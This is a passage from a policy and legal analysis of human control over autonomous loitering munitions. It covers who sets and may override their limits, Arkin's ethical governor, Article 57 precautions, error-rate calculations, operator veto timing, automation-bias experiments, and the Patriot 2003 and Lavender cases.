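| Limit | Setting in the valley | Who sets it | Who may change or override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Air-defence vehicles only | Developer builds it; state authority approves it | State authority, after new tests and, for a new kind of target, a new review |
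| Minimum match score | The level used in the tests | State authority | Commander may raise it |
| Boundary | Six square kilometres | Commander, within the approved terrain | Commander may redraw it before launch; operator may shrink it in flight |
| Time limit | Twenty minutes | Commander, up to the approved thirty | Operator may end the search early |
| Cap on attacks | Three | Commander | Operator may lower it |
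| Protected sites | A clinic and a school | State authority supplies the list; commander adds to it | Only the state authority may remove a site |
| Abort and self-deactivation | Stop on command; disarm at every limit | Developer builds them; state authority approves them | Operator or commander may abort; nobody may switch off self-deactivation |
| Lock on settings | Tightening only after launch | Developer builds it; state authority approves it | Nobody in the field |
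| Records | All settings, matches, refusals and commands | State authority specifies them; developer builds them | Nobody may edit them |

Dividing authority this way gives each decision to someone with the relevant knowledge. The developer knows how the classifier behaves but not which roads are busy tonight. The commander knows the roads but wants the launchers destroyed, which is a reason not to let the commander decide how much evidence is enough. The state authority has the test results and no mission to complete. The operator has the latest information but perhaps only seconds to use it, so the operator can only restrain the weapon.

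Separation also limits the damage that one mistaken or compromised person can do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would let a military require several officers to agree to certain classes of attack. Each officer would have a separately administered check, and the weapon could use force only if all of them allowed it. This makes sense for a rare, planned attack on a sensitive target, but for routine strikes it might produce several reflexive approvals instead of one.

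A commander will sometimes have a good reason to go beyond a limit. For example, an enemy launcher might stop 300 metres outside the valley to which the weapon is confined, just before friendly aircraft arrive. It is better to require a new mission, with a new boundary and a fresh check of what is on the ground, than to let the commander suspend the old boundary. If there is no time for that check, the attack needs a weapon for which a person chooses the target.

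Commanders do not see some limits because the developer has built them into the design. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends certification that would open such design choices to review before the military awards a contract. The developer's authority should then end at delivery. The White House memorandum of June 2026 already says that no company may be able to disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppliers' own restrictions on their models are a separate dispute.

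### The ethical governor

Most of the limits above are numbers or lists. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor was an attempt to encode the laws of war themselves. Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype in 2009 with funding from the US Army Research Office. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out, and works in four steps:

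1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compares these with a set of prohibitions. If the proposed attack breaks even one, the governor blocks it and reports which one to the operator.
3. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot holds its fire even though nothing forbids the strike.
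4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to others. If every option would do too much harm, it blocks the attack.

The design keeps prohibitions from the laws of war in a long-term store, and two people must give permission to change them. It keeps the rules of engagement for a single mission in a short-term store. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that a message would also go to military lawyers for review after the action, which might discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

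The team demonstrated the governor in a simulator with an uncrewed aircraft that would otherwise attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release points that would damage either building, then allowed the strike from one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi.

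The demonstrations show that a program can apply such rules consistently once it has the facts. The simulator supplied those facts, and the team acknowledged that accurate target discrimination was a major assumption of their research. If someone has surrendered or is wounded, the governor's algorithm calls friendly forces to take them prisoner, but neither scenario tested how a robot would recognise such a person. Arkin told Hyman that "you never really know" when asked whether the Pentagon would use the design.

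### What a rule cannot settle

The governor used a table to determine whether the possible deaths in the taxi were acceptable. The table ranked military necessity from one to five and collateral damage from none to high. At necessity level two, it allowed low damage but not medium, while at level five it allowed even high damage. The team called the values purely hypothetical. In a real weapon, someone would have to choose them. That person would be deciding in advance how much harm to bystanders, including people like those in the taxi, was acceptable for a target of each rank.

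Proportionality depends on military advantage, which can change while a target's rank in the table stays fixed. Destroying a launcher may matter greatly while friendly aircraft are on their way, and very little an hour after they have landed. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes both proportionality and the distinction between military and other objects as fundamentally difficult to assess, and therefore difficult to turn into constraints.

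Defenders of the table can fairly reply that human staff also use thresholds when they estimate civilian harm. But a program can use a threshold to forbid strikes without using it to authorize them. It could refuse any strike expected to harm more than a set number of bystanders, or any bystander at all, and leave a person to judge whether any other strike is justified. For munitions that nobody supervises closely, a limit of zero is the easiest to defend, though it still relies on the sensors to detect people in the blast area.

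It is hard to establish whether someone is a civilian or is surrendering, even though the rules protecting them are easy to write. Software can at least force people to check again. It can block an attack based on information more than ten minutes old, or end the search for a target when a camera detects people on a road that was meant to be empty. A person then has to decide whether to start again.

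The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article from September 2026, argues for "hardcoding human control". A developer can make a weapon wait for an authorised person's command, but no code can make that person look at the picture properly. *Law at the Speed of AI* also claims too much for software when it describes machine-executed rules of engagement as the commander's judgement applied to each engagement. The rules are instructions the commander gave earlier, and the machine will follow them even if the commander would now judge differently.

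### Learned components and a program that can only refuse

The developer of a classifier chooses the training pictures, and the training process produces millions of numbers that usually separate launchers from lorries. The classifier contains no written definition of a launcher, so an engineer can't read through it to find the line that makes it mistake a crane lorry for one. Tests can only estimate how often it makes that mistake.

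The other limits do not need a trained classifier. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* distinguishes rules, which typically specify what to do in a given context, from constraints, which specify what must not happen. With the software limits written as constraints, a strike may go ahead only if

*inside the boundary* AND *time remaining* AND *attacks below the cap* AND *match above the minimum* AND *clear of protected sites* AND *no abort*.

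Adding a condition to this list can never allow a strike that the other conditions would block. Doctrine statements in Aegis, by contrast, can trigger actions as well as prevent them, which may be one reason operators found it hard to follow how the statements interacted.

A list this short suits formal verification, the use of mathematics to establish whether a program has a stated property. Engineers can prove that the program never issues a strike command while any of the conditions is false, whatever the combination of inputs, including those no tester thought to try. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* calls this a mathematical certainty that a particular state will never be reached. That certainty covers only the values inside the program. A proof that the munition never strikes while its estimated position is outside the valley does not establish that the estimate is correct.

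There is therefore a good case for putting these checks in a separate, simpler program that sits between the classifier and the warhead and can block a strike but never start one. Aviation has similar devices. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention flight envelope protection, which stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft outside its operating limits. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) cites SAFEGUARD, a 2016 "assured safety net" for uncrewed aircraft.

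Keeping the programs separate also helps with updates. If engineers retrain the classifier because the enemy has covered its launchers with tyres, the blocking program stays the same and the proof about it still holds. Reviewers can then concentrate on the new classifier's mistakes. *Law at the Speed of AI* also proposes a register of each weapon's approved model, with periodic checks. A weapon would lose its permission to operate after an unauthorised learning update. The proposal's worked example is a fictional exercise with a search-and-rescue drone, so it is unknown how the scheme would perform in combat.

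American policy does not distinguish clearly enough between trained classifiers and short programs such as boundary checks. Scharre (2023) noticed that the revised Directive 3000.09 says verification and testing will "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons meet its requirements, whereas the earlier version said they would "ensure" it. The softer wording suits a trained classifier, since no test can ensure that it will never misidentify a lorry. But it is too weak for a boundary check of a few lines, because the developer can prove that the logic is right and test the sensors that feed it.

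The blocking program has weaknesses. If it takes its position from the same receiver as the rest of the munition, one fault can make both fail, so it should have an independent source where weight and cost allow. It can't prevent an attack on a crane lorry that the classifier mistakes for a launcher if the attack is inside the valley, within the time limit and under the cap. It will also block some lawful strikes, and soldiers who watch a launcher escape as a result will press for a way to switch it off. The state authority can then use the records of refused attacks to check whether the limit was wrong or had prevented an attack on a lorry.

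## The commander's limits on a mission

A commander decides where and when a gunner's shell will land. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) contrasts this with weapons that apply force to a "what". The commander of the loitering munitions can influence where and when they strike only by limiting the mission. Software can enforce a boundary, a deadline and a cap on attacks, but someone still has to draw a boundary that excludes the busy road and set a deadline before the morning traffic.

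### Article 57 when nobody knows the target yet

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include the staff officer who draws the search area as well as the commander who approves it. Some states declared when they joined the Protocol that certain precautions concern only officers above a particular level. A speaker at an International Institute of Humanitarian Law round table (IIHL, 2021) rejected that reading and said the duties fall on whoever has the authority and practical ability to carry them out.

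The ICRC treats each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack, but holds that all of these attacks begin at activation, the last point at which a person can assess whether they are lawful. It cites the CCW's rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine. On this view, the commander has to judge every strike the munitions might make, anywhere in the area and at any time before they disarm, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

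The commander has much the same work even if, as Sari holds, munitions do some of the checking in flight, because someone still has to forecast what they will find.

| Duty | When a person picks the target | When the munitions will pick it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the target is military | Examine this vehicle | Find out what else in the area could match |
| Choose means that reduce civilian harm | Choose a weapon to suit this target | Consider a weapon that a person directs, or munitions that an operator can stop |
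| Weigh civilian harm against military advantage | Estimate who is near this vehicle | Judge the worst place and moment at which a strike could happen |
| Prefer the less dangerous of two equally useful targets | Leave the launcher beside the school | Draw the boundary to exclude the school |
| Warn civilians, if circumstances permit | Warn people near the target | Warn drivers off the roads before launch |
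| Cancel if the facts change | Hold fire | Keep a working link, or set a deadline before the facts are likely to change |

The law requires feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The ICRC adds that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not fulfil these duties by itself, and that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a piloted drone could carry out the mission while its pilot watches the road, the commander may have to use the drone. But the ICRC also considers it relevant whether certain weapons need to be saved for later targets that are more important or where civilians are at greater risk. A commander who has one piloted drone and must attack a launcher beside a hospital tomorrow may have good reason to send the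 autonomous munitions into an empty valley today.

Warnings are a problem because the launcher crews would hear them too. A district-wide night curfew would reveal less to them and also keep lorries off the roads.

The ICRC gives an example of proportionality that is close to the invented mission. A force that sends loitering munitions against radars, as part of a larger air attack on an air-defence system, may value each strike by what it contributes to the whole attack. The whole attack must be a finite event with defined limits, so an open-ended patrol wouldn't qualify. On the ICRC's reading, a commander can't justify mistaken strikes the same way, by weighing four lorries against nine launchers, because an attack that civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to trigger is already indiscriminate, however many launchers it destroys.

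### How long a judgement stays valid

The facts behind a decision to launch go out of date at different speeds. The launchers will still be military objects when the search ends, but the nearest lorry may move within minutes. The deadline has to be short enough for the fact that changes fastest.

A rough calculation can help to set it. Suppose a reconnaissance drone shows an empty road just before launch. After that, lorries arrive independently at an average of *λ* per hour, and the munitions wrongly match a share *p* of them. The chance of at least one wrong match within *t* hours is

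1 − e^(−*λpt*)

which stays below 1% as long as *λpt* is no more than about 0.01. If one lorry passes every two hours at night and *p* is 1%, the search can last two hours. By day, with twelve lorries an hour, it can last five minutes. If many of the lorries carry cranes and *p* is really 10%, even the night search has to end after twelve minutes.

The law does not set a 1% threshold, so the commander would have to defend that figure or a stricter one. The formula also fails if lorries travel in convoys or if shelling sends a whole village onto the road at once. Last week's traffic count may be useless if the front has since moved.

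A commander's judgement about an attack can stay valid for longer if new information keeps coming in. The ICRC says that commanders should keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. A drone that stays over the road helps only if someone can recall the munitions when a lorry appears. Not every state accepts that people must keep such control throughout. Turkey told the Geneva expert group in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, that the adopted text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A force that gives up the ability to recall its munitions has to set a deadline short enough to make recall unnecessary.

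### Area, time and the number of attacks

Suppose the commander first draws an area that holds 10 air-defence vehicles and 400 civilian lorries. Testers have established that the munitions recognise 90% of air-defence vehicles and wrongly match 1% of lorries. The table gives the average number of matches, assuming there are enough munitions to examine every vehicle.

| Search | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share wrong |
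|---|---|---|---|
| Large area: 10 targets, 400 lorries, one look at each | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| Smaller area within it: 8 targets, 40 lorries, one look at each | 7.2 | 0.4 | 5% |
| The ground left out: 2 targets, 360 lorries, one look at each | 1.8 | 3.6 | 67% |
| Large area again, ten independent looks at each | 10 | 38 | 79% |

Nearly a third of the matches in the large area are wrong, because there are forty lorries for every target. Shrinking the area loses about a fifth of the right matches but removes nine-tenths of the wrong ones. A commander who extends the search from the smaller area to the larger therefore adds two wrong matches for every right one.

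Even in the smaller area, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 40 lorries will match the weapon's target profile, and on the ICRC's reading that is probably enough to make the attack indiscriminate. The commander could wait for a curfew, close the road or send munitions that an operator can stop.

A longer mission produces more wrong matches even if no new lorry arrives, because the munitions keep passing the same ones. A lorry with a 1% chance of being wrongly matched on each pass has a 9.6% chance of being matched at least once in ten passes, so about 38 of the 400 lorries are wrongly matched. The extra passes can find at most one more target, since the munitions found nine of the ten on the first pass.

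A cap of two attacks limits the total damage. In the large area, the munitions would hit 0.6 lorries on average instead of four, and 1.4 air-defence vehicles instead of nine. The mission ends after the second strike, so repeated looks no longer add to the risk of hitting a lorry. The cap does not make either strike more accurate. Each still has a 31% chance of hitting a lorry, and the chance that at least one does is just over half. With the same cap in the smaller area, that chance is about 10%.

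A cap is least useful when the targets have gone. If the air-defence vehicles drove off an hour before launch, every match in the large area is a lorry, and there is a 91% chance that the munitions will use both attacks on lorries by the time they have looked at each lorry once. Outdated information about the enemy can therefore endanger civilians as much as outdated information about traffic.

### When errors are not independent

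These calculations assume that each wrong match is independent of the others. In practice, the munition may match the same four lorries every time because they carry folded cranes. Ten looks would then wrongly match four vehicles, not 38, so a long search would be less dangerous than it appears from the table, as long as the same lorries stay in the area.

Shared errors also undermine a rule that a munition may strike only if a second munition also matches the vehicle. If the two munitions' errors are independent, the rule reduces the expected number of wrong matches in the large area from 4 to 0.04, while losing about one right match. If both run the same classifier and both misidentify cranes as launchers, the second munition repeats the first one's error and the expected number stays at 4.

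An average can also mislead when the errors fall on only a few days. Suppose that only crane lorries cause wrong matches, and that they pass through the district one day in ten, in a convoy of forty. The average is still four wrong matches a day, but on nine days out of ten the munitions hit no lorries. On the tenth day, four matches in five are wrong, and a mission capped at two attacks is almost certain to hit at least one lorry.

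A commander can plan around a convoy of cranes by asking when it travels, but only if the commander knows that the weapon may mistake cranes for targets. The planning staff should therefore receive the test results for each kind of lorry, preferably on one page. They should also receive any known way of fooling the sensors, because a decoy that works once is likely to work on every munition in the group.

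### How the limits reach the operator

A commander's carefully chosen limits can still fail to reach the person who loads them into the weapon. These limits are usually passed on through three kinds of instruction.

Rules of engagement are directions from higher authority about when, where and against what forces may use force. They may be stricter than the law but can't permit what it forbids. For these munitions, they might let only a brigade commander authorise searches in which individual strikes don't need approval, and forbid such searches on roads with more than five lorries an hour. If they allow searches of up to thirty minutes, the commander still has to judge how long the particular road will stay empty, rather than copy the maximum into every order.

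Staff normally approve a listed object as a target. When an autonomous weapon will search for its own target, they can approve only a type of vehicle, in a stated area, until a stated time. The approval should expire when the search ends, or the next shift may assume that the area is still open for attack.

The mission order turns all this into settings and instructions. For the smaller area, it might read:

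- Search only inside the attached coordinates, which exclude the market road and the school.
- Launch at 03:00, provided that the drone has shown the main road empty within the past five minutes.
- Disarm at 03:20.
- Make no more than two attacks.
- Use only the approved target profile and software version.
- End the search if a lorry enters the area or the drone's picture fails.
- Do not extend the search. The commander may order a new one after a new traffic count.

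An operator can check each line of a precise order, even when tired and rushed. But someone can still mistype a coordinate or confuse local time with the military's standard time, so a second person should compare the loaded settings with the order before launch.

A commander can write a clear order without a new treaty. The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS called on states to keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command, have people assess the legal obligations, and provide training in both the instructions and the weapon's limitations. This was only a draft, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes the report adopted in September for not fully reflecting the progress of the talks.

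### The pressure to widen the limits

Most autonomous weapons in service defend against missiles and similar objects in places without civilians. In March 2026 the ICRC warned of a trend towards looser limits on where forces use them and what they use them against.

Two accounts from Ukraine suggest that when the choice of area is the main limit on a mission, the weapons may kill anyone inside it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten autonomous drones that struck a field near Bakhmut two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". That may be acceptable in a front-line field if someone has checked that civilians have left.

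Letting a drone choose its own target in a city would be reckless. Rosenquist (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation*, relays New York Times reporting on a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage said operators had programmed the drone to fly to the area, where its onboard AI reportedly chose what to hit. This evidence is second-hand, but if it is right, the fault could lie in the classifier, the target profile or the decision to send such a drone into a city at all.

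On the invented mission, the pressure to extend the search would probably be more ordinary. Twenty minutes have passed without a match, the munitions have fuel for another forty, and the launchers are probably just over the ridge. The commander wants them destroyed before friendly aircraft arrive. The temptation to extend a search is strongest when it has found nothing, but that is also when an extension is most dangerous. If all eight vehicles were still in the smaller area and in view, and the munitions had examined each of them, a weapon that recognises 90% of them would be extremely unlikely to miss every one. They have probably left or hidden, so the next match is more likely to be a lorry.

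A lack of complaints about past missions is also a poor reason to widen the limits, because mistakes may have gone undetected. A munition destroys itself and much of what it hits, and nobody may have inspected the wreckage. The drivers' families also have no way to report a mistake to the unit that launched the munition.

The commander should name someone to watch for signs that the plan no longer fits the situation. Before launch, these include a traffic count above the planned figure, a report that the launchers have moved, and snow or fog in which nobody has tested the munitions. The curfew may also end early, or the friendly aircraft may turn back, which would remove much of the reason for the attack.

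Between missions, drone footage of the struck vehicles gives the best check on the estimates. Suppose the plan predicted that 5% of strikes would hit lorries, and the footage shows two lorries among the first ten vehicles destroyed. If the estimate were right, a result at least that bad would occur less than one time in ten. That doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, but the commander should suspend the searches until someone finds out what the two lorries had in common.

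## The operator's task of supervising and stopping an attack

The commander's order tells the operator of the loitering munitions to end the search if a lorry enters the area. Once a munition has matched a vehicle, the operator can prevent a mistaken strike only by doing four things in turn:

- see the vehicle, and the feature that made the munition match it;
- understand what the picture shows, for instance that the long box on the roof could be a folded crane;
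- decide whether the attack should continue;
- get a stop command to the munition while it can still break off.

A display that shows only a dot on a map and a match score of 94% is not enough, because it gives the operator no grounds for rejecting the munition's target identification.

### A veto that arrives too late

Suppose a munition sends an alert as it begins its dive, twelve seconds before impact. The radio link takes one second in each direction. The operator needs two seconds to notice the alert, six to understand the picture and three to decide and press the button.

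| Event | Seconds after the alert |
|---|---|
| Alert reaches the screen | 1 |
| Operator notices it | 3 |
| Operator understands the picture | 9 |
| Operator presses stop | 12 |
| Munition hits the vehicle | 12 |
| Stop command would have arrived | 13 |

The operator formally has a veto, but the munition explodes before the command arrives. Saving one second on the link would not help much, because a diving munition also needs time to pull out. If it can't break off in its last two seconds, the operator's steps and the link together must take ten seconds instead of thirteen. Most of that reduction would have to come from the nine seconds for understanding and deciding, which are the reason for involving a person. Because people vary in speed, an average of ten seconds would still leave the operator late about half the time.

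Lengthening the twelve seconds is more practical. The developer could make the munition circle for a while after a match and send the operator the picture before it dives. That would use fuel and give a launcher time to drive away, but the operator would be able to stop the attack.

### Watching several munitions at once

Suppose the munitions now give thirty seconds' warning, and three of them send alerts at once. An operator who handles the alerts one at a time gets a command to the first munition after 13 seconds and to the second after 24. Reaching the third would take 35 seconds, so it strikes before anyone has properly checked its target.

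This problem is easy to miss in average workloads because matches can come close together. Thirteen matches in a six-hour search average about one every 28 minutes, but lorries travel in convoys, air-defence vehicles may park near one another, and munitions launched together reach the area together. A convoy of crane lorries could set off several dives within seconds, when the veto matters most. The developer can reduce the risk by letting only one munition dive at a time.

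According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), one constraint on traditional weapons is that a person can control only one drone. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot supervising several drones could overlook a civilian aircraft in a list of targets that arrives too fast. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the arithmetic above supports it.

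Long quiet periods also make it hard for operators to stay alert. After the Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the general in charge of the US Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification request, got no reply and fired in self-defence. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they followed their rules of engagement.

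The inquiry found many contributory causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have reflected what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could see little of the wider air picture. The army had trained battery crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

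The Ministry of Defence estimated that the crew had about one minute to act. It thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The psychologist John Hawley, who led the US Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootings, puts the time at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different things. The British inquiry is the better source on timing because it had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides. If its figure is right, the crew had five times as long as the operator in the twelve-second example. They still fired because they had little information that could have made them doubt the computer.

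As a safeguard, commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

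These were two of only eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the war, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. It called for operators to have more control.

Operators had also become worse at the tasks still left to them. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for twelve years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. The Army's inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". Hawley traces the mistakes to engineers, trainers and commanders who had expected operators to make up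 for known software errors without testing whether they could.

An operator can also be wrong to distrust a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

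### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the opposite error is called algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

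Participants changed their answer in 23% of the trials in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants also changed their answers more often when the pictures were harder or the adviser was described as well tested.

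These rates do not measure automation bias directly, because they include people who were right to take good advice. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, since they got only 53% of the practice pictures right, when guessing would have produced 50%.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier pictures, which participants could check against a guide. Following AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. When they counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

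Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The 516 cadet trials are about the number expected if every easy picture with AI advice was counted, so the 45% seems to include trials in which the participant's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change.

The cadets' results are encouraging but do not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, took the survey three years after the civilians and were much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right compared with the civilians' 52%. The statistical adjustment accounts for only some of these differences. The cadets were also students who took part for a small amount of course credit, and no one's life depended on their decisions.

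Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Their participants, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

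When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In those cases accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. Participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first seen civilians, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

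### How far the results carry over

The percentages from these experiments can't be compared directly, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the adviser disagreed. The tasks also differed. Participants in the West Point study could check the pictures for themselves, whereas in the drone simulation the evidence was gone by the time the robot spoke. A weapons operator who sees only a score is closer to the second situation. This difference is a plausible explanation for the differing results, but no experiment has isolated it.

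Neither task closely resembles supervising a munition. Participants answered before they received the machine's answer, which may have helped them stand by their own. An operator with a veto usually learns of a match after the munition has made it, and the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has not prompted them. An operator who fails to stop a bad attack makes a similar mistake, and none of these experiments measured how often that happens.

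The results are therefore good evidence that people often follow bad advice when they are unsure, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained operator would let a munition hit a lorry. Training and experience could lower the real rate, while fear, fatigue and boredom could raise it. The armed forces can measure it by including crane lorries in exercises without telling the operators, and counting how many dives the operators stop in time.

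Studies closer to military work have mixed results. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none said that they had followed its advice blindly. But people may defer to a machine without noticing or admitting it, and they may trust it more readily to identify what is in a picture than to give moral advice.

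*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that automatic cues did not improve people's detection of undersea threats at the times of day when they were alert. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying for missions launched at three in the morning, when operators may be tired.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

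The debate about Lavender, the Israeli military's target-recommendation system, concerns the same weakness in a slower process. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, that the system had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The account came from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war, according to the passage reproduced by Progressive Hub.

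In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" in the early stages of the war. The source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was a man. Common Dreams quotes a source identified as B., who may be the same person and who spoke of verifying a target for "just a few seconds". According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the Israeli military replied that the system's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. The column gives the system's reported error rate as 10%.

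Kahn and colleagues say that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute how the military used Lavender to the confidence level its commanders had agreed to accept. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony about one period, so it can't be generalized to every strike in the war. But neither the military's reply nor Kahn and colleagues' account gives a typical review time. A commander's decision to accept a high error rate also does not show that anyone checked individual targets carefully.

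If the reported figures are right, the review could have caught few of the errors. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve 180 targets in an hour, and 18 of those would be wrong at a 10% error rate. Checking only that a target was male would not catch any man whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

Lavender only recommends targets, but it affects human control because it determines whose names the reviewer sees. A reviewer who approves nearly every name has left the selection to the program, even though a person authorises each strike. The Conversation describes a related system, Where's Daddy?, which reportedly alerted the military when people marked by Lavender returned home, often to their families. If reviewers barely checked Lavender's recommendations, a mistake in one could lead to an attack on a house with a family inside.

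The reviewers also seem to have had more freedom to take their time than the operator of a diving munition, since nothing in these accounts suggests that a target would have been bombed automatically if they had taken an hour. Reviews were short because the army demanded targets and, according to Longreads, chose not to require officers to check why the machine had selected them. Other armed forces also want to work faster. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in a US Army corps, using the Maven Smart System to bring together targeting data, matched the performance of a cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. That saving in staff may be worthwhile, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

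### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A slower tempo has the most direct support from a real incident, because a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. But extra time does not guarantee careful checking. In the drone simulation, participants could study the last image for as long as they liked, and most still deferred to the robot. Time helps when new information will arrive or when the operator has something to examine. However, Hawley accepts that a Patriot crew facing a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed if people had to take part in each engagement. Operators of munitions that hunt launchers can usually wait.

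Some experimental evidence, mostly from outside the military, suggests that interface design can reduce overtrust in a machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive the advice, or giving it only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, although the participants' task was to plan healthy meals. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias supports designs that encourage people to check the machine's output independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

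For the munitions, this suggests showing the picture before the score and asking the operator what the vehicle is. The screen could then show pictures of a launcher and a crane lorry beside the original picture. The screen should also show in plain words what each command will do. A warning that bringing the launchers to ready would start an automatic attack might have saved the F/A-18's pilot.

The evidence on training is encouraging but indirect. West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than civilians, though other differences may explain part of this. The nine-country survey suggests that a short introduction to AI could even make operators more trusting, although it compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. After 2003 the US Army taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications and added incidents like the shootings to their courses. Hawley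 wrote in 2017 that training times had not grown much and that crews still changed jobs before they became expert. He also reported that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Training should therefore include many unfamiliar cases in which the machine is wrong, and some in which it is right but looks wrong, so that operators don't just learn to press stop.

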